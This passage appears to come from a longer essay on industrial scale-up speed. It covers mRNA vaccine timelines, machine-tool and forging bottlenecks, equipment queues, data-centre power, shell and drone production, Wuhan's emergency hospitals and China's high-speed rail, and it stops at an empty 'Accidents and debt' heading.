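An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cause the body's cells to make a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. Once scientists know the virus's genetic sequence, they can write the instructions on a computer. Moderna, an American biotechnology company, and government scientists did this in two days. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed the other main mRNA vaccine.

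| Date | Event | Days from the published sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and its partners settle their vaccine's sequence | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes its first batch for human trials | 27 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives it | 65 |
| 27 July | Both vaccines enter large trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech report strong protection | 303 |
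| 11 December | American regulators authorise their vaccine | 335 |

The two days were enough only because of many years of earlier work. Researchers had learned how to stop the immune system from attacking the mRNA and how to deliver it into cells in tiny fatty droplets. They had also learned from work on related coronaviruses how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize.

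Designing the sequence faster could have saved at most two days. Nearly everything after that was done to find out whether the vaccine was safe and worked in people. BioNTech hedged much as Groves had, testing four candidates in early trials before choosing one for the large trial in July.

The large trials could not show how well the vaccines worked until enough volunteers had caught the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. By the final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had fallen ill, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. Cases would have accumulated about twice as fast with twice as many volunteers or twice the infection rate around them.

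The trial would still have involved other waits. The two doses were three weeks apart, and cases counted only from a week after the second, so no volunteer could contribute evidence of protection for the first four weeks. American regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half the participants. The length of that period was a judgement about risk, not a biological limit like the time an immune response takes to develop. Researchers could have measured protection sooner by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but a study of a few hundred young, healthy people would have revealed little about rare side effects or protection in the elderly.

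The companies expanded manufacturing while the trials were running, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away. But in November Pfizer cut its production target for 2020 from 100 million doses to 50 million, citing slow supplies of raw materials. The droplets contain four kinds of lipid, or fatty molecule. Only a few suppliers had made two of these, and only in small amounts. They had to increase production and show that each batch was pure enough to inject.

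Filling the vials was another constraint, because it requires sterile production lines and most of the world's were already busy with other medicines. Rival drug companies, including Sanofi and Novartis, agreed to fill vials for Pfizer and BioNTech. Trained workers were also scarce. In spring 2021, Lonza, which made the active ingredient for Moderna in Switzerland, struggled to staff its new lines.

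BioNTech avoided part of the problem by taking over a working Novartis plant in Marburg, Germany, along with its staff. It announced the purchase in September 2020 and was making mRNA there by February 2021. Like the wagon works at Nizhny Tagil, the site already had much of what the new product needed. Pfizer cut the time to make and release a batch from 110 days to about 60. Much of that time was spent on quality tests, some of which had to allow time for any microbes to grow.

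Pfizer and BioNTech made about 3 billion doses in 2021, some sixty times their reduced target for 2020. Shorter trials would therefore have saved fewer lives than the number of months saved would imply. If regulators had authorised the vaccine in September 2020, the companies would have had very few doses to deliver, and shortages of lipids, filling lines and staff would have started to limit deliveries three months earlier.

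## Why do machine tools, large forgings and power equipment take so long to get?

The vaccine makers needed sterile filling lines that other drug companies had already booked. Most buildups face a similar wait, because a factory can't start until somebody else has built its machines. Some of the longest waits have been for machine tools, very large steel forgings, and the turbines and transformers that supply electricity.

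### Machines that make machines

A machine tool is a power-driven machine, too heavy to carry, that shapes metal. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) starts from a narrow definition, covering only machines that cut metal away as chips, such as lathes, drills and milling machines. *Machine-Tool Shortages* (Senate Select Committee on Small Business, 1952) also includes presses and hammers, which squeeze or beat metal into shape.

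A lathe can turn the shaft of an aircraft engine or the spindle of another lathe. As Time's *Booming Tools* puts it, machine tools "can also reproduce themselves". A government at war therefore has to choose whether new tools go to arms factories or to toolmakers, who could use them to make more tools later.

Suppose the toolmakers own 1,000 machines, and each machine helps make one new machine a year. The table shows how many machines the arms factories would have received in total under three policies.

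| Policy | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship everything | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Keep the first year's output | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Keep the first two years' output | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Keeping the first year's output is worthwhile only if the war lasts more than two years, and keeping the second year's as well only if it lasts more than three. Nobody knows at the start how long the war will last, so the best policy is uncertain. Real toolmakers would grow more slowly than in this calculation, since they need skilled workers, castings and bearings as well as machines.

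### The American shortage of 1940–42

According to Time's *Bottlenecks*, most American toolmakers were small family firms with little capital to expand, and their most specialised machines could take up to two years to build. Then European governments, the American armed services and the car industry all ordered at once. Exports normally took 20 to 25 percent of output, but Time reported a best guess of nearly 50 percent during 1940.

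| Year | Machine-tool deliveries, $ million | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 200 | |
| 1940 | 450 | 2.3 |
| 1941 | 775 to 840 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| 1942 | about 1,540 | 1.8 to 2.0 |

The figures up to 1941 come from two Time articles, *Tooling up for 44-54?* and *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, which give different figures for 1941. An official gave the 1942 figure to the Senate committee ten years later.

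In December 1942 the War Production Board announced that machine tool output was fifteen times that of 1939, which is too high to fit the annual totals. It also said that more than $1 billion of orders remained unfilled, or nine months' work (Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942)). But $1 billion over nine months is about $111 million a month, less than seven times the 1939 average. The Board may have counted backlogs differently or compared output with an unusually poor month.

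At first, most toolmakers resisted pressure to expand, preferring to ration their customers during 1940, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. They added only 30 percent to their floor space that year but more than doubled their sales, so most of the increase must have come from using their existing space more intensively. By December their backlog equalled about a year's work at full capacity.

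In early 1941 the government's priorities director, Edward Stettinius, told toolmakers to stop supplying civilian industry, *Time* reported. President Roosevelt also asked officials to put every useful machine tool in the country to work, either where it stood or at a new site, according to *Army may send skilled men back to work (5-3-41)* (1941).

Toolmakers also increased their workforce from 43,000 in 1939 to 110,000 in 1941, or 2.6 times, while the value of deliveries grew 4.2 times. The value of deliveries per worker rose by about 64 percent, probably through longer hours, longer production runs and higher prices. The Cleveland firm Warner & Swasey made 80 machines a month in 1939, 300 in mid-1941 and 750 in mid-1943, when it was running a second plant.

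All this effort shortened the wait only from about twelve months to nine. Demand had grown almost as fast as supply. Early in 1942 the War Production Board asked for $166 million of tools a month, and the industry delivered about three quarters of that.

### Why orders collapsed in 1943

In May 1943 the Board announced that the country finally had enough plants and machine tools to win the war. It ordered sweeping cuts in toolmaking and began to review $4.1 billion of approved projects for possible cancellation (Grey River Argus' *U.S. Production* (1943)). Yet output in the metalworking industries that used the tools rose by another 45 percent between 1942, when toolmaking peaked, and 1944, according to Ristuccia and Tooze's index.

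Orders for tools fell so early because they depend mainly on how fast other industries are adding capacity. If factories own 100,000 machines and replace 5 percent of them a year, they normally order 5,000 a year. To double their capacity within a year, they would order 105,000. After that they would need only 10,000 replacements a year, so toolmakers would lose nine tenths of their orders even though the factories were busier than ever.

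Weapons also came into use long after the tools that helped make them were ordered. Time traced the weapons in use in 1942 to tools manufacturers had ordered in late 1940. Tools made in 1942 would produce weapons for late 1943 or 1944. By 1943, officers who expected victory within two years therefore had little reason to order more tools.

More machine tools might not have helped much. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied German industry at the end of the war, estimated that Germany had more machines per worker than the United States. But German labour productivity grew more slowly during the war. Ristuccia and Tooze point out that German factories relied on half-starved forced labourers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the machines themselves.

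### The same shortage, ten years later

Toolmakers had made about 800,000 machines during the war, and the government then put 300,000 surplus ones up for sale, according to American Machinist's *1940s*. It sold many for 15 or 20 cents on the dollar, and schools paid even less. One Florida high school kept a lathe in a shed and never uncrated it. The Des Moines University of Lawsonomy reportedly bought 62 machines for $4,480 and resold 45 of them for more than $120,000.

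Few companies wanted new machine tools at full price, and when the Korean War began in June 1950, the industry was delivering only about $25 million of tools a month. A machine took 6 to 12 months to build, but by July 1951 the backlog had reached 23 months of output. Toolmakers also needed new equipment before they could expand, as Time's *Production the Key to Rearmament* noted. They had to train recruits as well. Warner & Swasey hired nearly 1,000 people in the second half of 1950, when it had only 600 production workers to teach them, and its own measure of efficiency dropped from 90 to 57.

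The shortage spread to the weapons factories. Buick needed 7,296 machine tools to make a new jet engine but had received only 1,140 by March 1952. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney took 15 months to double its output instead of the planned 9, partly because it lacked tools.

From the summer of 1951 the government raised the toolmakers' price ceilings, gave them materials and gave them priority in getting tools. It also placed more than $1 billion of "pool orders", which let toolmakers start building before a private customer had ordered. Monthly deliveries rose from $48 million in July 1951 to $86 million in January 1952. The measures came within months of each other, so it isn't clear from these figures which mattered most. The toolmakers had asked for help in September 1950, and the committee blamed officials for the year's delay.

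The United States would start a new buildup from a weaker position. It had about 20 percent of the world machine-tool market in the early 1980s, but more than two thirds of its machine-tool firms closed over the next few years, according to ITIF's *Mapping Industrial Strength* (2025).

### How to make a very large forging

Machine tools cut metal to its final shape, but the largest steel parts first need forging, which means squeezing or hammering hot metal. Forging closes up small cavities in the steel and breaks up its coarse grain, so the part is less likely to crack. Turbine rotors and the vessels that surround nuclear reactor cores both need it. A typical large piece goes through these steps:

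1. Steelmakers melt the metal and pour it into a mould, often under vacuum to draw out hydrogen, which can crack steel. A block of several hundred tons takes days to solidify.
2. Workers heat this block, called an ingot, to about 1,200°C.
3. A press squeezes it. The steel stiffens as it cools, so the ingot usually goes back into the furnace several times. To make a ring for a reactor vessel, the crew punches a hole through the middle and widens it.
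4. The piece cools slowly, then spends more time in a furnace to even out its structure and let hydrogen escape.
5. Machinists cut it roughly to size, and inspectors send ultrasound through it to find hidden flaws.
6. Workers heat it again, quench it in water or oil to harden it, and reheat it to make it less brittle.
7. Machinists finish the surfaces, and inspectors test the piece again. If they find a serious flaw, the whole job may have to start over.

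Heating a thick block takes long because the heat has to travel from the surface to the centre. If *L* is half the thickness and *α* is the steel's thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly heat spreads through it, then:

time ≈ *L*² / *α*

The time increases with the square of the thickness because a block twice as thick has twice as much steel behind each square metre of surface, and the heat has twice as far to travel. Together, these effects make the time four times as long. For steel near forging temperature, the thermal diffusivity, *α*, is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second.

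| Half-thickness | Calculation | Heating time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.0625 / 0.000006 ≈ 10,400 seconds | About 3 hours |
| 1 m | 1 / 0.000006 ≈ 167,000 seconds | About 46 hours |

The second block is four times as thick and takes 16 times as long. By then, the centre of a flat slab would have covered about nine tenths of the gap between its starting temperature and the furnace temperature, assuming the surface was at furnace temperature the whole time. A round ingot heats faster because heat enters from all sides. Heating often takes longer than the formula predicts because workers raise the temperature gradually to avoid cracking the steel. A hotter furnace would shorten the heating only slightly before it damaged the surface.

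A hollow shape can shorten this time a lot. A reactor vessel's wall is roughly 20 centimetres thick, so its half-thickness is 0.1 metres and the formula gives less than half an hour. Designers can also weld a vessel together from several smaller forgings, but inspectors then have more welds to check during construction and over the reactor's life.

Fully heating the thicker block five times would take less than ten days in total. Slow cooling and hydrogen removal can add weeks. So heat flow sets a minimum time for a given piece, but it can't explain a wait of several years. A wait that long comes mostly from how few presses and furnaces can handle the piece.

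### The Heavy Press Program

The United States had that problem with aircraft parts. During the Second World War, Allied engineers examined captured German planes and found wing spars made in one piece. German factories had shaped them on giant presses, the largest of which could exert 30,000 tons of force. A part pressed in one piece is stronger than an assembly of smaller parts, and it needs much less cutting, which frees machine tools for other work.

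The US Air Force urged a heavy-press programme as early as 1942, according to Lieutenant General Kenneth Wolfe, but its first press, an 18,000-ton machine in Massachusetts, was not ready until 1946. The largest German press was in the Soviet zone and went to Russia. When Wolfe tried again in 1948, the aircraft industry was not interested, largely because manufacturers thought their need for such presses did not justify the high cost.

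By 1952 the Air Force had changed its mind and planned eight forging presses of 25,000 to 50,000 tons and nine extrusion presses, which force metal through a shaped opening. It expected the programme to cost about $400 million, with the first press ready for testing in late 1953 and the rest by early 1955. The Air Force later cut the programme to ten presses, and its two 50,000-ton forging presses began operating in 1955.

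Thirteen years passed between the first proposal and the largest presses. At least four of those years, from 1948 to 1952, were lost mainly because the intended customers saw no need for the presses. The presses were also hard to build. Wolfe wanted a 75,000-ton press, but Samuel Anderson, the official responsible for aluminium, told the committee that the existing plan already put a heavy load on the country's machining and construction capacity. A press that size contains steel parts weighing well over a hundred tons each, which only a few foundries and machine shops could make.

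Reactor builders later waited for presses too. Around 2008, when many countries were planning nuclear plants, Japan Steel Works was almost the only company that could make the largest reactor-vessel forgings from a single ingot of about 600 tons. It could supply only a few sets a year, so reactor companies reserved production slots years ahead. The company spent heavily to expand, but many of the expected orders disappeared after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

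### Queue time and fabrication time

Much of a lead time can be waiting. The Project Production Institute gives the example of a piece of offshore oil equipment with a lead time of 48 months. The order waited about 30 months before production began. Production then took about 18 months, but workers or machines were busy with the item for less than three of them, and it sat between operations for the rest. The institute also cites data-centre equipment with an average lead time of 15 weeks, only two of which were production.

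Suppliers have reasons to keep a queue. A steady backlog keeps expensive machines and skilled workers busy, and a long quoted lead time puts pressure on customers to order early. Queues also grow quickly when a factory is nearly full. In the simplest model, a single shop handles one job at a time, orders arrive at random and jobs vary in length:

average wait before a job starts = average job length × *u* / (1 − *u*)

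Here *u* is the share of time the shop is busy. If jobs take three months on average, the wait is 12 months when the shop is busy 80 percent of the time and 57 months when it is busy 95 percent of the time. The busier shop produces less than a fifth more, but the wait is almost five times as long. Real factories work on many orders at once, so their waits are shorter, but they follow the same pattern.

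Large power transformers have one of the widest gaps between delivery time and manufacturing time. A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, and a large one can weigh hundreds of tons. Workers stack thin sheets of special steel into a core, wind copper coils around it, insulate the coils with paper, dry the paper under vacuum for days and fill the tank with oil. The drying sets a physical minimum on manufacturing time, but only of days. In a growth model that excludes queues, fabrication takes about three months, while buyers wait years.

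Gas turbines, which burn gas to drive a generator, take longer to make. Their hottest blades are often single crystals of metal, which a foundry grows by drawing a mould slowly out of a furnace. Only a few foundries can do this well, and jet-engine makers use them too. Before the current boom, buyers usually waited two or three years for a large turbine. Fabrication can't take longer than that, so most of a seven-year wait must be time spent in the queue.

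| Equipment | Date | Wait | Time in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine tools | 1951 | 23 months' backlog | 6 to 12 months |
| Offshore oil equipment | 2017 | 48 months | 18 months |
| Data-centre equipment | 2017 | 15 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Large transformers | 2025 | About 2 to 4 years | About 3 months |
| Large gas turbines | 2025 | Up to 7 years | Less than 2 to 3 years |

The waits in the last two rows are typical of supplier quotes from 2025. Such quotes go out of date quickly because a queue can grow or shrink within months, while production time changes slowly. The distinction between queue and production time also applies to other scarce machines, including the lithography machines that print circuits on chips.

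A customer who jumps the queue only pushes others back. For the whole industry to deliver sooner, it has to make more transformers or turbines a year, which may require more electrical steel, trained coil winders, foundries and test halls. Better scheduling could remove much of the idle time inside a factory, but it would help less where one scarce machine is already running day and night.

### Finding power for a data centre

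Builders of AI data centres can put up a building in months and then wait years for electricity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, avoided both waits at its first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, which it finished in 122 days. It moved into an empty appliance factory in 2024, so much of the slow work was already done, as it was for the Soviet tank makers who restarted in existing halls.

At first, the local grid could not supply nearly enough power for 100,000 AI training chips. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and used batteries to smooth sudden changes in demand. A 150-megawatt substation entered service only in spring 2025, months after the computers started running.

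Trailer-mounted turbines arrived quickly because they had already been built. They usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large power station does, and those at Memphis led to a dispute over air pollution. One company can rent the available machines, but if twenty companies try, most will have to wait for new ones. The 122 days are therefore a poor guide to how fast a whole industry could expand.

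### Shells and drones since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created sudden demand for artillery shells and small drones. Both sides fired shells faster than their suppliers could replace them, and both came to rely on drones that a pilot steers through a camera.

Making artillery shells requires heavy industry. Workers heat a steel bar, press it into a hollow body, machine it, heat-treat it and fill it with molten explosive, which they cool carefully so that no gaps form. The United States made about 14,000 of the standard 155-millimetre shells a month in early 2022 and around 40,000 by late 2024. The Army wanted 100,000 a month by late 2025 but missed that date.

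Money alone could not produce the missing presses and explosives. The United States had stopped making TNT in 1986 and relied on foreign suppliers. It did not order a new TNT plant, in Kentucky, until November 2024, with production due in 2028. Europe also had few explosives plants. The United States could have kept more of this capacity after the Cold War, but it had few orders for such plants to fill.

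Small drones needed almost no new heavy equipment. Ukrainian workshops bought motors, cameras, batteries, radios and circuit boards, many of them Chinese, and screwed or soldered them together. Denain and Rivière report that production started in artisan workshops, with no traditional factories, and reached more than 2 million drones a year.

Drone parts were available because other industries already used them in huge numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes 7 billion cameras a year, so 2 million drones with one camera each would need about 0.03 percent of a year's output. If drone production rises much further, they expect propellers, and possibly chips, to run short first, though they think propeller production would be fairly easy to increase. Drones also carry explosives, but far less than a large shell does.

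This contrast does not show up in the growth rates from Denain and Rivière, who have shell production growing 1.7 times a year and drone production only 1.32 times. But their drone figure covers the whole world and probably includes many drones unrelated to the war. The number of presses, furnaces and chemical plants a product needs seems a better guide to how soon production can begin to rise. By that measure, output of even a complicated product can rise quickly if its parts are already mass-produced.

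### Why makers hesitate to expand

Suppliers may have good reason not to build more factories even when they could sell every turbine or shell they made. A new plant may take two years to build and need ten years of steady orders to pay for itself. If the boom lasts four years, the owner gets two good years and then has to maintain an empty building. Prices may fall even further if customers sell equipment they no longer need, as happened to the toolmakers after 1945.

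Backlogs can also exaggerate future demand, because worried customers may order early or place the same order with several suppliers. The turbine makers had recent reason to be careful, since General Electric had announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business in December 2017, when demand for large turbines was weak. A company that had doubled its capacity shortly before would have lost more.

Governments can take over some of this risk, as the American government did in the Second World War by owning many of the new factories. In 1952 the Senate committee recommended storing surplus tools instead of selling them, and considered faster tax write-offs and fully equipped standby plants. Long contracts can also reduce the risk if the supplier trusts the customer not to cancel them.

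There was little of that trust during the Korean War. The Air Force wanted far more vertical lathes than the Bullard company could make, so Bullard agreed in September 1951 that Fisher Body, a division of General Motors, would build 757 of them. Each would cost about $90,000, compared with about $38,000 for one made by Bullard. Two months later Bullard reported that it could find no contractors who wanted the lathes. The Air Force checked its plans and found that it had reduced its aircraft programme and could use other machines. The government cancelled the contract in February 1952, when Fisher was a few weeks from delivering its first lathe.

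## How does China build hospitals in days and railways in a few years?

Builders can avoid a long wait for equipment by designing around what factories already have in stock. Wuhan did this in January 2020, when COVID-19 patients had filled its hospitals, and built Huoshenshan, a 1,000-bed emergency hospital, in ten days.

### Ten days at Huoshenshan

The designers started from the drawings of Xiaotangshan, a temporary hospital that Beijing had built for SARS patients in 2003. Xiaotangshan also had 1,000 beds and took seven days to build, according to *Medical resources and coronavirus disease (COVID-19) mortality rate*. Xiao (2020) reports in *Demystifying the hospital built in 10 days* that the Wuhan planners had 24 hours to adapt the design to their site.

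The dates below come mainly from *Strategic management and risk control of emergency hospital construction* (Zhu, Wang and Li, 2023) and Construction+ Asia's *Wuhan hospital built in 10 days to battle coronavirus*.

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| 23 January | The city orders the hospital; crews start levelling the site at 10 p.m. |
| 24 January | Managers set up a site command at 1 a.m.; heavy machines arrive before dawn |
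| 27 January | Levelling ends and the first room units go up |
| 28 January | Steel frames for a two-storey ward go up |
| 29 January | Crews finish the waterproof membrane under the hospital; the main assembly of the wards begins |
| 31 January | Electricians finish the power supply, with 24 transformers |
| 1 February | Crews complete the intensive care unit and operating theatre |
| 2 February | The city hands the hospital over to army medical staff |
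| 4 February | The first patients arrive |

The height of the ground varied by up to 10 metres, it rained for the first four days, and crews had to move about 150,000 cubic metres of earth. The contractor took 1,400 workers from five other projects in Wuhan to begin levelling the site, according to ENR's *Ultrafast-Track Wuhan Hospitals Accept First Patients, But More Beds Needed*. Crews worked day and night. Estimates of the peak workforce range from 2,000 to 10,000, probably because some count only people on site at one time and others count every shift.

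Factories supplied the rooms as steel boxes of about 10 square metres, each with space for two beds. Manufacturers had different boxes available, so the designers kept changing the drawings to fit what arrived. Installers put in the ventilation, oxygen pipes and medical equipment last because they needed finished rooms to work in. The ventilation had to keep air pressure in the wards lower than outside, so that air would leak in and not carry the virus out.

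A hospital could be handed over before it was fully working. Wuhan's second emergency hospital, Leishenshan, is usually said to have taken 12 days. Work began on 25 January and the first patients came on 8 February. A doctor quoted by the National Health Commission (2020) arrived the next day and found many areas still without medical instruments. The hospital was not fully operational until 20 February, 26 days after work began, according to Bailiss in *Leishenshan Hospital*. Its builders had an easier start than those at Huoshenshan, because the site was a level car park with a concrete base 30 centimetres thick.

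Both hospitals were light, temporary buildings. Leishenshan closed on 14 April and Huoshenshan on 15 April, after treating 3,059 patients over 73 days at Huoshenshan. Bailiss notes that the room units were not durable enough for long-term use. Permanent hospitals take far longer. The Dabie Mountain medical centre, in the same province and also with 1,000 beds, began construction in 2013, had its structures complete in 2016 and was due to open in May 2020. Nobody was hurrying that project until the epidemic, when crews quickly made it ready for patients, so durability explains only part of the difference in construction time.

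*Country Parks as Sites of Emergency Medical Facility* counts 39 emergency facilities that China built on the Xiaotangshan model during the pandemic. The main companies that built Huoshenshan were state-owned, which ENR reports let them bypass the usual permits and most contract negotiations with hundreds of suppliers. A private builder with the same prefabricated units and cranes would have needed an emergency order to start that quickly.

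### Broad Group's towers

Broad Group, a company in Changsha that started out making air conditioners, uses factory-made sections for permanent towers. It put up a 30-storey hotel in 15 days around the end of 2011 and a 57-storey tower, Mini Sky City, in 19 working days by early 2015. Trucks brought steel floor sections with pipes and ducts already inside, and crews lifted them into place and bolted them together. The crews did not have to wait for concrete to harden before adding the next floor.

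Most of the work on Mini Sky City happened before the 19 days of assembly. Broad's vice-president, Xiao Changgeng, said the factory had spent four and a half months making the tower's 2,736 modules. Crews assembled the tower in two stages, and the 19 days exclude both the foundation work and the long wait for official approval between the stages. Fabrication and assembly together still took less than six months. A conventional crew adding one floor a week would have needed over a year for the frame alone.

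In 2021 Broad assembled a ten-storey block of flats in under 29 hours, using stainless steel modules the size of shipping containers. Stainless steel costs several times as much per ton as ordinary structural steel, but Broad argues that factory production saves labour and that the building should last much longer because the steel doesn't rust. The savings over a building's life depend on owners keeping it for many decades, which Chinese owners often have not done.

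Critics also questioned whether towers assembled so quickly would be safe in an earthquake or a fire, especially Sky City, an 838-metre tower Broad proposed for Changsha. Broad pointed to its diagonal steel bracing and to shaking tests on models. Those tests are relevant to earthquakes but provide little evidence of how thousands of bolted joints will age.

Few other developers have adopted the system, even for ordinary blocks too low to be affected by height limits. Factory modules are cheapest when every floor is the same, and saving a few months is worth less to a developer who has already spent years obtaining land and permits. Broad has blamed regulators for some of its own setbacks. Officials stopped Sky City in July 2013, days after groundbreaking, because it lacked approvals, and Mini Sky City shrank from 97 storeys to 57 because of a nearby airport.

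### 50,000 kilometres in 17 years

High-speed railways have to carry heavy loads for decades, so their builders can't use light temporary structures. China still built them faster than any other country. The table gives the length of the network at the end of each year. The 2025 figure comes from Xinhua's *China adds 1,625 km of new rail lines* (2026), and the others come from chinadata.live's *China High-Speed Railway Mileage* (2026).

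| Year | Km | Year | Km | Year | Km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 672 | 2014 | 16,456 | 2020 | 37,929 |
| 2009 | 2,699 | 2015 | 19,838 | 2021 | 40,213 |
| 2010 | 5,133 | 2016 | 22,980 | 2022 | 42,252 |
| 2011 | 6,601 | 2017 | 25,164 | 2023 | 45,000 |
| 2012 | 9,356 | 2018 | 29,014 | 2024 | 47,000 |
| 2013 | 11,028 | 2019 | 35,379 | 2025 | over 50,000 |

The largest annual increase was 6,365 kilometres, in 2019. The government plans to add about 10,000 kilometres from 2026 to 2030, or 2,000 a year, according to Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology* (2026).

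Individual lines took three to five years:

| Line | Length | Construction began | Opened | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin | About 117 km | July 2005 | August 2008 | 37 |
| Wuhan–Guangzhou | 1,068 km | June 2005 | December 2009 | 54 |
| Beijing–Shanghai | 1,318 km | April 2008 | June 2011 | 38 |

The Beijing–Shanghai line is eleven times as long as the Beijing–Tianjin line but took almost the same time to build. Its builders divided it into many sections and worked on them all at once, with 130,000 workers and engineers, according to Railway-News. With enough crews and machines, a longer railway doesn't take much longer to build, because the total time depends on the slowest section.

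### Casting a viaduct

Much of the Chinese network runs on viaducts. The World Bank's *Cost of High Speed Rail in China One Third Lower* (2014) explains that viaducts displace fewer people and use less farmland than embankments. Standard designs also made them cheap. The most common span is about 32 metres long and weighs several hundred tons.

No ordinary road can carry such a span, so contractors cast the spans in temporary yards beside the line:

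1. Workers assemble a cage of steel reinforcement and lower it into a mould.
2. They fill the mould with concrete and let it harden.
3. They pull steel cables tight inside the span. This squeezes the concrete so that it doesn't crack when a train bends it.
4. A carrier with dozens of wheels drives the span along the finished part of the viaduct.
5. A launching machine lowers it onto the next pair of piers.

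A thousand kilometres of viaduct needs about 31,000 spans of 32 metres. One launching machine placing three a day would take 28 years. Fifty machines, each with its own yard, would take about seven months. The piers have to be ready first, but crews can build them at hundreds of places at once.

The yards and carriers are expensive, so contractors need many kilometres of identical viaduct to pay for them. Lawrence, Bullock and Liu (2019) found in *China's High-Speed Rail Development* that teams moved their equipment from one project to the next because they could count on a steady supply of work. The American toolmakers and their customers had no such assurance during the Korean War.

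### Waiting for concrete

Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction between cement and water, not by drying. The main reaction is roughly:

2(3CaO·SiO₂) + 6H₂O → 3CaO·2SiO₂·3H₂O + 3Ca(OH)₂

The first product, calcium silicate hydrate, grows around the cement grains and binds the sand and stones together. As the layer thickens, water takes longer to reach the cement inside, so the reaction slows down. Engineers normally specify concrete by its strength at 28 days. These are typical figures for ordinary concrete at about 20°C:

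| Age | Share of 28-day strength |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 15–20% |
| 3 days | 40–50% |
| 7 days | 65–70% |
| 28 days | 100% |
| 90 days | 110–120% |

Heat speeds up the reaction that hardens concrete. By a common estimate, the reaction runs about seven times as fast at 60°C as at 20°C, so a day in steam at 60°C hardens concrete roughly as much as a week at 20°C. Concrete cured above about 70°C may crack years later, because crystals that should have formed early grow inside it, and its final strength is usually lower.

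Additives also help concrete gain strength sooner. Superplasticisers do this by letting wet concrete flow with less water, which leaves fewer pores. Accelerators speed up the hardening reaction, but the cheapest, calcium chloride, corrodes steel and is unsuitable for spans with tensioned cables. Concrete made with special cements can carry traffic within hours but costs more.

Steam curing lets workers remove a span from its mould after a day or two. They can tighten some of the cables then, but Chinese practice is to wait until the concrete is about ten days old for the final tensioning. Young concrete creeps more, or keeps deforming slowly under a steady load. If workers fully tighten the cables too early, the span bends upwards more than intended and the track is no longer level.

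A ten-day wait for curing delays the first span but need not reduce a yard's output. If each span occupies a mould for three days, nine moulds produce three spans a day. The spans can then wait in a storage area, so the yard needs more land and moulds, but not concrete that cures faster.

### Waiting for the ground

An embankment squeezes water out of the soil beneath it, and the ground sinks as the water escapes. Lawrence and colleagues report that on Chinese lines where the track rests on a concrete slab instead of loose stone, the ground may settle no more than 1.5 centimetres after construction. On lines with loose stone, the limit is generally 10 or 15 centimetres, because maintenance crews can pack more stone under the rails.

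Settlement follows the same square law as heating a block of steel. The time for 90 percent of it to occur is about:

time ≈ 0.85 × *H*² / *c*

*H* is the distance water has to travel to escape, and *c* measures how easily it moves through the soil. For soft clay *c* may be about 1 square metre a year. If the water has to travel 5 metres, the ground needs 0.85 × 25 / 1 ≈ 21 years to settle.

Builders shorten the settling time by pushing vertical drains into the clay about a metre apart. Water then travels only about half a metre sideways to reach a drain, and most of the settlement takes months. Builders can also squeeze the soil harder by temporarily piling extra earth on top. Chinese rules still call for roughly six months of measurements before crews lay slab track on an embankment, because engineers cannot be sure from a few samples how the soil along the whole route will behave.

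A viaduct avoids most of this wait because its piers stand on piles that reach firmer ground, so choosing viaducts saved time as well as land. Adjacent piers must still settle by no more than 5 millimetres relative to each other.

### Tunnels and testing

In a tunnel, only a few people and machines fit at the rock face. A crew drills holes, sets off explosives, clears the fumes, carries out the broken rock and supports the new roof before drilling again. Each round lengthens the tunnel by 2 to 4 metres. The tunnel might advance 100 to 200 metres a month at each face in good rock and less than 50 in bad rock.

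Two crews digging from opposite ends at 100 metres a month each would need 50 months to dig a 10-kilometre tunnel. If they dig a side passage to the middle, they can work outward from there too, and the main tunnel then takes 25 months plus the time for the passage. Boring machines can be several times faster in suitable rock, but they take many months to order and assemble, and a stretch of crushed or flooded rock can trap them. Tunnels partly explain why the hilly Wuhan–Guangzhou line took 16 months longer than the flatter Beijing–Shanghai line.

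Full testing can begin only when a long stretch of track, power lines and signals is complete. Lawrence and colleagues describe how inspectors first check the installed equipment, then run a test train repeatedly at different speeds to see whether the brakes, signals and communications work together. A safety assessment follows before passengers can travel, and formal acceptance usually comes after a year of trial operation. On the Beijing–Shanghai line, workers finished laying track in November 2010, and the line opened over seven months later. That interval was about a fifth of the construction period. More test trains could shorten this stage, but each fault still takes time to repair and retest.

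### Land, permits and money

China saves more time before construction starts than it does through any of these techniques on site. Construction usually starts less than a year after the main feasibility study begins, according to Lawrence and colleagues. A national plan has normally fixed the route before the study, and ministries and provinces do not reopen the decision. Years of debate can come first, however. Officials and engineers argued over the Beijing–Shanghai line from the 1990s, including over whether to use magnetic levitation.

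A joint venture of the national railway and the provinces builds each line. Provinces often contribute land as their share of the capital, so the authority that acquires the land benefits from delivering it on time. The law requires compensation for people who have to move, but they have much less power to delay a project in court than American landowners do. Construction of the line between Beijing and Shanghai began in April 2008. Seven months later, California voters approved a high-speed line that still carries no passengers.

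Money was also available when builders could use it. According to a 2010 World Bank paper, railway investment rose from $26 billion in 2007 to $88 billion in 2009, as the government spent heavily to counter the financial crisis. Several lines got earlier completion dates as a result. At one construction company, project managers could earn bonuses of up to 150 percent of their basic salary, depending on punctuality, safety and quality.

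### Accidents and debt

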